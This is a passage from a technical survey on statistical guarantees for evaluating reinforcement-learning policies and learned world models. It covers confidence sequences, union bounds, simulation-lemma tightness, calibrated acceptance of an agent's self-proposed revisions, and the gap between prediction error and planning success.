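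Changing the loss function doesn't fully solve this. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that sums a separate loss for each step can multiply the best candidate's squared error by a factor proportional to h. Another method keeps the factor constant but is computationally impractical. For a simple class of linear models, they prove under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can make the factor grow much more slowly than every power of h. When each step has two possible outcomes, an efficient algorithm can divide the factor h by any fixed constant.

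### Coverage of features instead of situations

Some recent work on evaluating a policy from old data replaces the plain coverage ratio with a less demanding measure. This work assumes that the policy's value is a weighted sum of known features of the situation, with unknown weights. Under that assumption, the data must be informative about the features but need not contain every situation.

Suppose the value is proportional to a single feature, the distance to the target. One standard measure of coverage is the square of the feature's average under the new policy, divided by the average of its square in the data. If the distance is always 5 in the data and averages 10 under the new policy, the measure is 100/25 = 4. The plain ratio is infinite whenever the new policy reaches a distance that the data lack, as it does here.

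This measure normally requires a further assumption about how the features change from step to step. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) removes that assumption and derives a more general measure, C, which reduces to the standard one when the assumption holds. For large enough samples, the error in the estimated value is of the order of √(C/n), where n is the number of samples, so if C is four times as large, the same error requires four times the data. C can be very large even if the data include every situation, because it contains the inverse of a matrix that can still be nearly singular.

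A good plain ratio is not always enough either. Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan (2025), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL*, consider data that cover every policy's situations to within a factor C₀. Earlier work had shown that if the assumed form fits only the evaluated policy's value function, the number of episodes needed can still grow exponentially with the horizon. Tkachuk and colleagues prove that if every policy's value is linear in d known features, and the engineer knows the old policy, a number of episodes of the order of

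C₀⁵ · h⁷ · d³ / ε²

is enough to estimate a policy's value to within ε, ignoring logarithms. For the fire fighters, C₀ is 16 once we include the current action, and h is 4. The first two factors alone come to about 17 billion.

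## Does the guarantee survive reuse of the data?

Hoeffding's inequality covers one policy and one sample size, both fixed before anyone looks at the data. Engineers usually test several policies and keep the best, or keep sampling until the interval is narrow enough. Either practice can make a bound with a stated failure rate of 5% fail far more often.

### Keeping the best of many policies

Suppose an engineer has 100 rover policies, each of which reaches the target in exactly half of its episodes, and runs each one for 100 episodes. At 95% confidence the one-sided Hoeffding margin is 0.122, so any policy with 63 or more successes gets a lower bound above its true success rate of 0.5. For a single policy this happens 0.6% of the time. But the highest-scoring of the 100 typically has 62 or 63 successes, and its bound is false 45% of the time, or 99.8% of the time if there are 1,000 equally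 good policies.

The policy with the highest score ranks first partly because of luck in its test, a problem statisticians call the winner's curse. *Inference on the Best Policies with Many Covariates* (2022) simulated a case in which no policy had any effect. Conventional confidence intervals for the top-ranked policies contained the true effect too rarely, and even less often as the analysis included more background variables.

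One remedy is the union bound. With K candidates, each gets a failure probability of δ/K, and the margin becomes

√( ln(K/δ) / (2n) )

For 100 policies, the union bound raises the margin from 0.122 to 0.195, and for 1,000 policies to 0.223. The number of episodes needed for a given margin grows with the logarithm of the number of policies. The engineer can instead run the winner for another 100 episodes and ignore the first test, which brings the margin back to 0.122. With 100 policies, this takes 10,100 episodes in total. The union bound would need 254 episodes per policy, or 25,400 in total, for the same margin.

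Fresh episodes may be unavailable if all the data come from an older policy. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (2020) uses the union bound to choose among three policies in this setting. If each lower bound holds with probability 95%, all three hold with probability at least 85%. The method picks the policy with the highest lower bound rather than the highest estimate, because an estimate that depends on a few large importance weights can be high by luck. In synthetic tests it picked the best policy in every trial, while every other method failed at least once. On real data, methods that ranked policies by the estimate alone kept making mistakes.

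The union bound also requires a list of candidates fixed in advance. Suppose an engineer tests a policy in a simulator, adjusts it based on the result, and tests the new version on the same 100 random seeds. After ten rounds the engineer has tested only ten policies, but the bound has to cover every policy that different results could have led to. If the engineer sees only a pass or a fail after each test, there are at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 such policies, and the margin is 0.223. If the engineer sees the exact number of successes, there can be about 10¹⁸ policies, and the margin is 0.47.

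Evaluating a policy on fresh data removes the luck involved in choosing it, but not a systematic error in the model. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) considers evaluations that rely on a predictive model's estimates. These evaluations stay biased when the evaluating model is biased, even if the engineer chose the policy with separate data and a separate model. For example, two rover models trained on different episodes might both ignore the slope of the ground and so overrate steep routes. A planner that uses the first model picks a steep route, and the second model then overestimates that route's value too.

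### Sampling until the interval looks right

Kueffner and colleagues examine programs that estimate the highest probability with which any policy can reach a goal. Most of these programs collect samples, compute an interval for each transition probability, and find the range of values that the resulting interval model allows. If the range is too wide, they collect more samples and repeat.

Each round's intervals are valid on their own. The published proofs usually argue that only the last round matters, but this doesn't account for the program using the intervals to decide which round is last. With an ordinary 95% interval for an average, checking at two equally spaced sample sizes raises the probability of at least one miss from 5% to about 8%, and checking at ten raises it to about 19%.

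An example from Kueffner and colleagues shows how badly the guarantee can fail. Suppose the rover has to make a crossing, which succeeds with probability p, and then drive to the target, which always works. The true value is p, say 0.5. The program has hardly sampled the second step, so its interval for that step's success probability is still 0 to 1, and it takes all its further samples from the crossing. If U is the upper end of the crossing's interval, the program's range for the value is 0 to U. If the user has asked for a range narrower than 0.5, the program stops as soon as U drops below 0.5, which is when the range first excludes the true value.

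With enough samples, this happens with probability one. Hoeffding's margin after t samples is √(ln(2/δ)/(2t)). By the law of the iterated logarithm, the average of t fair coin tosses keeps straying from 0.5 by about √(ln ln t/(2t)), however large t gets. Since ln ln t grows without limit while ln(2/δ) stays fixed, the average eventually strays further than the margin. Kueffner and colleagues prove that the same is true of empirical Bernstein and Clopper–Pearson intervals, and of any other interval that contains the observed frequency and shrinks at the usual rate.

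However, "eventually" can mean a very long time. At 95% confidence, ln ln t exceeds ln(2/δ) only after about 10¹⁷ tosses. For the narrower Clopper–Pearson interval, the corresponding number is about 900. Consistent with this, Kueffner and colleagues found no case in which an existing program based on Hoeffding's inequality failed reliably, because the inequality is so conservative. But they cite earlier work showing that, for certain settings, Clopper–Pearson intervals miss the true value too often when sampling stops at a fixed width.

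The critique lists seven published methods built on this loop. Six of them reuse the entire failure probability in every round, which invalidates their proofs of correctness. Maximilian Weininger co-wrote both the critique and one of these six. The seventh, from 2019, divides the failure probability among the rounds, although a bug in its original code made the division incorrect.

### Intervals that hold at every sample size

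The remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals C₁, C₂, … that all contain the true value at once with the stated probability:

P( p is in C_t for every t ) ≥ 1 − δ

An ordinary interval guarantees only that P(p is in C_t) ≥ 1 − δ for each t separately. A confidence sequence guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, C_t contains p for every t at once, so an engineer can check the interval after every sample and stop for any reason. Kueffner and colleagues prove that this freedom to stop requires the stronger guarantee. If the intervals are valid under every stopping rule, they are also valid under the rule "stop at the first miss", so the probability of ever missing p is at most δ.

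In the simplest construction, the engineer fixes in advance a grid of sample sizes at which to compute an interval. The i-th size gets a share of δ, such as δ · 6/(π²i²), and the shares add up to at most δ. If the grid includes every sample size, Hoeffding's margin at 1,000 samples grows from 0.043 to 0.095. If it includes only 2, 4, 8 and so on, the margin at 1,024 samples is 0.066, but the engineer gets no new interval until 2,048.

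The shares must not shrink too fast. If each is half the previous one and the engineer checks after every sample, Hoeffding's margin never falls below 0.58, no matter how much data arrives.

Stitching fills the gaps in a sparse grid. It divides the sample sizes into blocks, each twice as long as the one before, and gives each block a share of δ. Within each block, it uses a bound that holds at every sample size simultaneously. This bound comes from Ville's inequality, which limits a gambler's wealth and also underlies the betting intervals for a policy's value.

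Betting uses Ville's inequality without any blocks. To test a candidate value q for the probability of success, we predict each outcome from the earlier ones and multiply the gambler's wealth by

(predicted probability of what happened) / (probability of it under q)

If q is 0.3 and the prediction is 0.4, a success multiplies the wealth by 1.33 and a failure by 0.86. When q is correct, these factors average 0.3 · 1.33 + 0.7 · 0.86 = 1. The average is also 1 for any other prediction, so the game is fair. As before, we reject q once the wealth reaches 1/δ. If q is wrong and the predictions approach the true success probability, the wealth grows exponentially in the long run.

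The table shows what these methods give for 400 successes in 1,000 trials at 95% confidence. In the betting row, the prediction before each trial is (successes so far + 1)/(trials so far + 2).

| Method | Interval | When it is valid |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.369 to 0.431 | at one sample size fixed in advance |
| Betting | 0.346 to 0.455 | at every sample size |
| Stitched Hoeffding | about 0.33 to 0.47 | at every sample size |
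| Hoeffding on a grid of every sample size | 0.305 to 0.495 | at every sample size |

Kueffner and colleagues also bet against whole distributions of next states. Their "value test" finds the lowest average future value under any distribution that the betting has not yet ruled out. It doesn't need a separate interval for each next state, so it avoids a union bound over them. In tests on single distributions, its range for the average value was sometimes narrower than the range from Clopper–Pearson intervals at a fixed sample size.

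### Where the 50-fold saving comes from

Kueffner and colleagues compared 20 methods on benchmark models with between 62 and about 345,000 states. They counted the samples each method took to reach a set accuracy, averaged over ten runs with a limit of 120 seconds each. A method's score is the geometric mean, across models, of its count divided by the best method's count, so a method that was best on every model would score 1.

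The value test scored 1.3. The 2019 method, the only earlier one they know of with a sound proof, scored 50 even after they fixed its code and improved its statistics. They base their claim that the new implementation needs 50 times fewer samples on average on this score, which compares the 2019 method with whichever method did best on each model. The value test alone needs about 38 times fewer samples than the 2019 method.

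Much of that saving is possible without confidence sequences. The 2019 method collects batches a thousand times larger than the newer versions of the loop do, which wastes samples on easy models. When Kueffner and colleagues ran the old loop with smaller batches, Clopper–Pearson intervals and a slower division of δ, it scored 5.9. The value test improves on this by a factor of about 4.5. One of the confidence sequences, a betting version of Hoeffding's inequality, did worse than the modified loop, with a score of 11.

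The new programs also divide δ differently. They split it among the state–action pairs, then build a confidence sequence for each pair. They can therefore update their value estimates after any sample and then sample the actions that currently look best.

### One audit for every later policy

Confidence sequences let an engineer look at the data while choosing the sample size. The engineer can also use the data to choose the policy if there is a confidence set for the model, because its guarantee holds for every policy at once.

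A confidence set helps when there are many possible policies. A rover with 100 positions, four actions and six steps has 4⁶⁰⁰ deterministic policies. Bounding all their values directly with a union bound would require about 280 times as many episodes for each policy as testing a single policy. A confidence set has to cover only 400 transition distributions, one for each pair of position and action.

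*Near-Optimal Provable Uniform Convergence in Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studies error bounds that use one dataset and hold for every policy in a class at once. It points out that these bounds cover policies chosen by any rule of thumb, including one that uses the same data. *Optimal Uniform OPE and Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) considers the class of all deterministic policies, which always contains an optimal one.

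Zhu and colleagues turn the idea into a rule for an agent that keeps proposing changes to its own behaviour. Each request compares a candidate policy with a reference policy. Before any requests arrive, the engineer carries out an audit, drawing n samples of the next state for every state–action pair. With D states and m pairs, let

r = √( (D · ln 2 + ln(4m/δ)) / (2n) )

The confidence set contains every model whose transition distributions are all within r of the observed frequencies in total variation. The proof that it contains the true model follows the proof of Weissman's inequality but extends the union bound to all m pairs. The union bound uses half of δ, and the other half covers the rewards, in case the engineer has to estimate those too.

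Now let u be the largest distance, over all pairs, between the learned model and the observed frequencies, plus r. If the audit is valid, the learned model's true error is at most u everywhere. By the value-difference identity, it then misjudges each policy's value by at most R̄ · h(h − 1)/2 · u, where R̄ is the largest reward. A comparison involves two policies, so the agent accepts the candidate only if

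S − R̄ · h(h − 1) · u − ξ > 0

Here S is the candidate's average advantage in simulated episodes, and ξ is a Hoeffding margin for the finite number of those episodes.

If the audit and the simulation margins are all valid, every accepted candidate is better than its reference. So the probability of ever accepting one that isn't is at most δ plus the sum of the simulation margins' failure probabilities. This bound includes δ only once, however many requests follow and however they depend on earlier results. It holds even if the learned model was trained on the audit data, because the confidence set doesn't depend on the model.

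The simulation margins, however, must account for selection among candidates. If an agent simulates K candidates and submits the one with the best simulated score, that score tends to overstate the candidate's value in the simulator (the winner's curse). Zhu and colleagues therefore require either a union bound over the K candidates or new simulated episodes, which take only computing time.

They also let the engineer stop the audit as soon as a candidate qualifies, provided the audit uses δ/(n(n + 1)) in place of δ after n samples per pair. The guarantee still holds because these values sum to δ over all n. This applies the earlier grid construction to the whole model.

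### What the controlled tests measured

Zhu and colleagues tested several acceptance rules in 240 small simulated worlds that had not been used to design the rules. The worlds had 16 states, four actions and episodes of 4, 8 or 12 steps. Over 11,520 requests, a rule that accepted every candidate with a positive predicted advantage made a harmful change in 5.10% of cases. A rule they call "decision-relative qualification", which weighs the predicted advantage against the model error relevant to that comparison, reduced this to 0.30%.

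The 0.30% does not measure the theorem's certificate, so the experiment supports the idea of comparing error with advantage, but the guarantee rests on the proof. Zhu and colleagues report that the certificate can reject every request when there are few samples. Under the formula, this happens when the allowance for model error is larger than any possible advantage. With 64 state–action pairs and δ = 0.05, the certificate can't accept any request with fewer than 89 samples per pair in a four-step world, or fewer than 1,188 in a twelve-step world.

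A separate experiment measured how many queries reusing the data saves. It used eight state–action pairs, compared with 64 in the larger worlds. The auditor knew that the probability of success was either 0.58 or 0.42 and only had to find out which. One shared audit took 83 queries per pair, or 664 in total, and covered 200 later requests. Repeating the audit for each request, with the 5% failure probability divided among the 200, took 219 queries per pair each time, or 350,400 in total.

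The ratio of 528 follows almost entirely from the design, since it is 200 requests multiplied by 219/83. The auditor's task was also much easier than the one in the theorem, which applies whatever the probabilities are. In a world with 16 states and four actions, estimating every distribution to within 0.08 in total variation takes 1,534 samples per state-action pair, or about 98,000 in total.

A more useful comparison is with direct testing, in which the engineer runs the candidate and the reference for real and compares their returns. Suppose an episode has four steps, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each candidate is better than its reference by 1. Even with an exact learned model, the theorem requires about 5,650 samples per pair, or 362,000 steps in total. If Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over the requests set the number of test runs, direct testing uses fewer steps than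 the audit until there are about 50 requests. With twelve steps and an advantage of 3, the audit uses fewer steps only after about 190 requests. The audit also requires a simulator that can start from any state and try any action.

Records of the agent's ordinary behaviour can't replace those samples in the audit. Zhu and colleagues built 400 pairs of worlds that produce identical records under the current policy but differ in the result of one action that the policy never takes. They tested a method for identifying whether the model or the agent's decision rule was at fault. Using only the records, it was right 50.25% of the time, no better than guessing. With enough queries about the untried action, it was right every time.

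### Calibration on past requests

Auditing every state–action pair is impossible when the environment is the set of software tools a language model can call. In such cases, Zhu and colleagues instead use a guarantee based on how wrong the predictions were on earlier requests.

In the researchers' tests, a language model proposes a tool call, and a second model proposes a revision and predicts how much better it would be (its advantage, S). The researchers set aside 20% of the requests for calibration. For each of these, they compute how far the predicted advantage was from the actual one, then subtract the simulation margin ξ and a score for how unreliable the prediction looked. They sort the n results from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the permitted failure probability. They add this number to a new request's unreliability score to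 get an error allowance B. The agent accepts the revision only if S − B − ξ is positive.

The proof assumes that the requests are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. With 99 calibration requests and α = 0.05, the rule takes the 95th smallest result. A new request's result is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it exceeds the 95th smallest calibration result with probability at most 5%.

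This guarantee is weaker than the audit's in two ways. First, it covers a single new request from the same population, so it no longer holds if the agent, the model or the way of proposing revisions changes. To cover 200 requests at once, the engineer would have to fix them in advance and use α/200 for each. Second, the 5% is a share of all requests, not of those with accepted revisions. If the agent accepts only one revision in ten, half of the accepted revisions could be harmful without violating the guarantee.

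The calibrated rule filtered revisions well. Averaged over three benchmarks, an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B made a fully correct call 63.5% of the time by itself, 50.8% when it accepted every revision, and 91.6% with the calibrated rule. The rule accepted revisions on 58% of requests. Those accepted revisions had an average loss score of 28% relative to the original call (100% is the worst), compared with 68% or more for the other rules. The score was 9% on one benchmark and 42% on another, so how far a user can rely on an accepted revision depends heavily on the kind of request.

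## How loose are the bounds?

Guarantees based on the largest model error often allow an error larger than the whole range of possible values, which makes them useless. They are loose because of the way they add up errors over time, their large constants, and the weight they give to the worst situation.

### How errors compound

In its usual modern form, the simulation lemma covers discounted rewards between 0 and 1 and a model whose transition distributions are all within an L1 distance ε of the true ones. If the rewards are exact, a policy's true and predicted values differ by at most

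γε / (2(1 − γ)²)

With γ = 0.99, no policy can be worth more than 100. An L1 error of 0.1 gives a bound of 495.

In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr trace the looseness to how the usual proof accumulates errors. The proof adds ε at every step, so its bound on the L1 distance between the true and predicted state distributions is tε after t steps. At ε = 0.1, the bound reaches 4 after 40 steps, although the L1 distance between two distributions can't exceed 2.

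They track the overlap of the two distributions instead, which is the sum over all states of the smaller of each state's two probabilities. It equals 1 minus half the L1 distance, so two distributions that are 0.1 apart have an overlap of 0.95. At least a fraction 1 − ε/2 of the overlap remains after each step, because within the overlap the two processes start from the same states with the same probabilities, and their next-state distributions overlap by at least 1 − ε/2. After t steps the overlap is therefore at least (1 − ε/2)ᵗ. At ε = 0.1 this bound is 0.36 after 20 steps and 0.13 after 40, and it never drops below zero.

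Only the probability outside the overlap can make the values differ, and it can change the reward at each step by at most 1. Adding up γᵗ · [1 − (1 − ε/2)ᵗ] over all steps gives the new bound:

|V(π) − V̂(π)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2))

| L1 error | Usual bound at γ = 0.99 | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 495 | 83 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 33 |
| 0.001 | 5.0 | 4.7 |

Lobel and Parr prove with a two-state example that no better bound is possible from γ and ε alone. For example, a rover might earn 1 at every step on firm ground and nothing once it is stuck. In reality it never gets stuck, so its value is 100. The model gives it a 5% chance at each step of getting stuck for good, which is an L1 error of 0.1. The predicted value is 1/(1 − 0.99 · 0.95), or about 17, and the difference of about 83 equals the bound.

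The tight bound is still large because a persistent error of this kind can make the predicted value that far off. But a bound is tight if even one environment reaches it, and the error can be much smaller in others. Suppose a stuck rover frees itself with probability 0.5 at each step, both in reality and in the model. The model's L1 error is still 0.1, but the predicted value is now 91, which is off by only 9.

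The new bound also helps least when the error is small. Lobel and Parr show that the usual bound is the best linear approximation to theirs as the error goes to zero. To guarantee that the prediction is within 1 of the true value, both bounds require an L1 error of about 0.0002. Confirming an error that small at 95% confidence takes about 180 million samples by Weissman's inequality, for a single situation with two outcomes.

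The bound on the value loss is twice as large. At an L1 error of 0.1 it is 166, which is again more than any policy can lose.

### Constants

For an episode of h steps with rewards in a range of 1, the usual proof bounds the difference between true and predicted value by h(h − 1)/4 times the L1 error. The bound on the value loss is twice that, or h(h − 1)/2 per unit of L1 error. The overlap argument improves this only slightly when episodes are short. With six steps and an L1 error of 0.2, it lowers the bound on the value difference from 1.5 to 1.31. (Mastin and Jaillet's factor of 1 − κ has the same effect. Their full expression for the value loss is twice Lobel and Parr's finite-horizon bound, with one extra step for the final reward.)

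Theorem 2 of Congeduti and colleagues has 2h²|R| in place of h(h − 1)/2. For rewards between 0 and 1 and six steps, the two multipliers are 72 and 15. The ratio approaches 4 as the horizon grows. One factor of 2 comes from measuring rewards by their largest absolute value instead of their range, and the other comes from bounding h(h + 1) by 2h².

The table shows how many samples per history are needed for a slack of 1 in value at 95% confidence. It covers the six-step rover, whose rewards range from −0.5 to 10.

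| How the multiplier is computed | Multiplier | Samples per history |
|---|---|---|
| 2h²\|R\| | 720 | 10 million |
| Mastin and Jaillet, with a final reward | 220 | 940,000 |
| h(h − 1)/2 times the range of one reward | 158 | 480,000 |
| Range of what the rover can still earn | 57.5 | 64,000 |

The last row assumes that the rover can collect the 10 only once. With k steps left, its remaining return then lies between −0.5k and 10. After the first step, this range is at most 12.5 wide, whereas the row above allows for five more rewards of up to 10 each.

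Better constants reduce the sample count by a factor of more than 150 without any new theory. About four million test episodes are still needed for the 64 full-length histories, even if all are equally common. Testing one policy directly took 254 episodes, but that bounds the policy's value, not its value loss.

### The worst situation

The remaining looseness comes from the maximum over histories. Suppose the rover's model has an L1 error of 0.2 after certain plan records and is exact after all others. At each step, the records with errors occur in 1% of episodes. With the smallest multiplier in the table, the bound on the value loss is 57.5 · 0.2 = 11.5, almost the full range of 13.

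Weighting the error by how often it occurs, as the value-difference identity does, reduces the limit to 0.115. This limit holds for every policy here because the rover can't influence the satellite.

### Test error and value loss in three small problems

In their 2021 experiments, Congeduti and colleagues tested whether a lower average test error goes with a lower value loss, which their theorem suggests but doesn't prove. They used the rover, traffic and fire-fighting problems. For each, they trained an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, on samples from a random policy (10,000 for the rover and traffic problems and 100,000 for the fire-fighting problem).

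After successive epochs (passes through the training data), they built a small model from the current network and computed its optimal policy exactly. They then ran that policy in the full simulator to measure its value. Because the planning was exact, a poor result could not come from a weak planner. They repeated the procedure several times with new data and networks.

In the traffic problem, the agent controls one of four intersections and loses one unit of reward for every waiting car. It must predict which cars will arrive from two roads, and cars that leave its intersection may come back later by another route. In one plot, value loss and test error have a correlation of 0.638. Congeduti and colleagues also found high correlations for the rover, including two variants in which the satellite acted at random or followed a fixed rule. For the fire fighters, they report only that the policy's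 value rose as the test error fell.

These results support log loss as a training objective, but they can't replace a guarantee. Test error and value loss both tend to fall during training, so they would correlate even if neither affected the other. The number of epochs would correlate with value loss for the same reason. A correlation also stays the same if we multiply every value loss by 100, so it doesn't bound any one policy's value loss.

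The experiments also didn't test whether the bound is informative. In the traffic and fire-fighting problems, h is 4 and |R| is 2, so the multiplier is 64. Because returns lie between −8 and 0, Theorem 2 is informative only if the largest L1 error is below 1/8. The experiments measured average scores, which can't confirm that the largest error is that small.

The networks for each problem also had the same architecture, training objective and kind of data, so they may well have made errors in similar places. Models built differently can have the same average error but make errors in different places.

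### Does better prediction lead to more success?

In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) changed which parts of the state a model got wrong while keeping its total error nearly fixed. In their grid world, an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state, but only six of them affect the task. The others describe things like a colour and a wandering object. With two models whose total errors differed by 1%, the agent succeeded in 97% and 37% of episodes. Across 55 models, success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with error on the six relevant numbers.

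The planner in this experiment used only the relevant numbers, so errors in the others could not have affected it. The result confirms the mechanism but does not show how common it is. It also depends on knowing which numbers matter. Wang and colleagues tried to estimate this from a learned model and report a negative result.

Learned models of images are a harder test. Many are latent world models, which predict a compressed representation of the next image instead of the image itself. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits the error of such models into a part that is the same for every action the agent might take and a part that is the error in how the outcomes of different actions differ. The shared part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. Yet in six of those 14, correcting only the differences between actions ranked the actions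 better than correcting only the shared part, although it left more total error.

This makes sense because a planner compares actions, and an error that shifts all the predictions equally may leave their order unchanged. But in a separate test with another model, correcting the shared part of the error worked better on two tasks. Min and colleagues also trained models to reduce the part of the error that differs between actions, but could not confirm that this made the agents more successful.

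In an extreme case, they also removed the part of a model's training that keeps its representations of different images apart. The model's prediction error fell by a factor of about 10,000, but the agent's success fell on every task because the representations had collapsed, which made them easy to predict and useless for planning. An error measured in a model's own representation therefore has no fixed relation to reward. The L1 distance between probabilities of real outcomes doesn't have this problem.

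Video generators show a similar gap between looking right and being useful. In *World-in-World*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) let agents use such models to simulate the results of several plans before choosing one. They measured success in closed-loop use, where the agent acts, observes the result and plans again. Models that produced more attractive images did not reliably lead to more success. In a task where the agent must identify a partly hidden object, success rose with what they call controllability, the similarity between the predicted images and what the agent saw after acting. Since controllability is a kind of prediction accuracy, the study is evidence against judging a model by how good its images look, but not against accurate prediction.

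The world models did help the agents. In the recognition task, an agent without one succeeded 50% of the time, and the best model raised this to 65%. With a smaller model, simulating an average of 11 futures per episode instead of 3 raised success from 53% to 61%. For robot manipulation, the best model raised the same kind of agent's success rate only from 44.5% to 46.5%. That is a difference of four successes over 200 episodes, which could easily be chance.

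In *WorldArena*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) combined 16 measures of video quality into one score for each of 14 models. The score correlated at 0.825 with human judgments of the videos but only 0.360 with success in planning. They tested only six models as planners. With six models, a standard 95% interval for a correlation of 0.36 runs from about −0.6 to 0.9, so the planning correlation is weak evidence by itself.

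### Separating the model from the planner

A low success rate doesn't prove the model is inaccurate. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) compared three trained versions of a latent world model on a simple navigation task. Their one-step prediction errors differed by up to a factor of seven. For goals 25 steps away, the more accurate versions succeeded more often. For goals 100 steps away, the least accurate version reached 80% of them within 150 steps, while the other two reached 14% and 26%. Each result comes from a single training run in one simple environment, so the ranking could change with another run.

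A follow-up paper, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), attributes the long-range failures to the objective that the planner used to score predicted outcomes, not to the predictions themselves. Singh also found that changing only how the test defined the goal reduced one version's success from 84% to 8%, with the same model, planner and 50 episodes.

*Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) separates failures caused by the model from those caused by the planner by running the same model with a better planner. If the better planner avoids a failure, the model can't have caused it. In tests on four models, a planner that held each decision for several steps, instead of choosing every action separately, raised success in 10 of 13 settings and did not significantly lower it in any.

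A high success rate can be equally misleading. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) found that, among the action sequences left at the end of the planner's search, the highest-scoring one succeeded about as often as one picked at random. The model had helped the search find a good group of sequences, but its scores did not reliably identify the best one. The agent could also recover from a poor choice by planning again after each new observation.

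The theorems on value loss assume that the planner finds the best policy in the model. If it doesn't, we have to add the planner's shortfall to the bound. An engineer who wants to know why a robot fails therefore needs to check the planner as well as the model.

There is also evidence that a good learned model can predict success rates well. In *ProWorld* (2026), a robot's policies interacted with a video model instead of the real world. Over 12 combinations of policy and task, the predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.95 with the real ones, compared with 0.33 and 0.67 for two other models. That is good enough to help an engineer choose which policy to test next. But the line that best fits the results is

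predicted rate = 0.82 · real rate + 10.5

with both rates in percent. A policy that really succeeds 10% of the time would get a predicted rate of about 19%. So even a correlation of 0.95 doesn't make the prediction a safe lower bound, and the engineer still needs some real trials to correct the bias.

### Certificates as the environment grows

The most direct evidence on looseness comes from computing two kinds of guarantee for the same policy. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) does this for policies that have to work in many related environments, called tasks. The tasks might be the same grid with different chances of slipping. The goal was to certify that a policy would reach a required value B in a new task drawn from the same unknown distribution.

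Their method draws n tasks, runs the policy m times in each, and computes a lower confidence bound on the policy's value in each task. It then counts how many of these bounds reach B. The final formula accounts for the limited number of tasks and the chance that a few of the bounds are wrong. Their grid experiment used 200 tasks with 1,000 runs each, and set the failure probability to 0.0001 for each task's bound and 0.01 for the final certificate. If all 200 bounds reach B, the formula certifies with 99% confidence that the policy's value will reach B in at least about 93% of new tasks.

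They compared the certificates from direct runs with those from an earlier method by three of the same researchers, which builds interval models from the data and computes the policy's worst value in them. In the test, the agent had to cross one of two slippery bridges on a grid to reach its target. With the same numbers of tasks and runs, the certificates from direct runs were consistently tighter. On a larger grid, the interval-model certificates became much more conservative, while those from direct runs stayed about as close to the measured performance as before.

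Suppose a rover must make a series of crossings, each with a 99% chance of success, and we have observed 990 successes in 1,000 trials of each. An interval model needs a separate Clopper–Pearson bound for every crossing, with the allowed 5% chance of error split among the bounds. Alternatively, we can run the whole route 1,000 times and compute one bound. The table assumes these full-route runs succeed at exactly the true rate.

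| Crossings | True chance of success | Guarantee from intervals | Guarantee from whole runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.58 |

With 50 crossings, some of the loss comes from sharing the failure probability, but most comes from assuming that all 50 success rates are at the bottom of their intervals at once. In whole runs, overestimates and underestimates partly cancel.

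Schnitzer and colleagues also tested their method on two simulated walking robots and a navigation task with continuous states, where a finite interval model isn't available. They used 50 to 200 tasks, with 100 to 1,000 runs per task. The certificates were close to the performance they measured over ten million runs, especially at the high levels of reliability that matter most for safety.

The comparison covers only one kind of grid world and concerns interval models, whose bounds are already tighter than one based on the single largest error. Like any direct test, the new method covers only one fixed policy, so changing the policy requires new runs in every sampled task.
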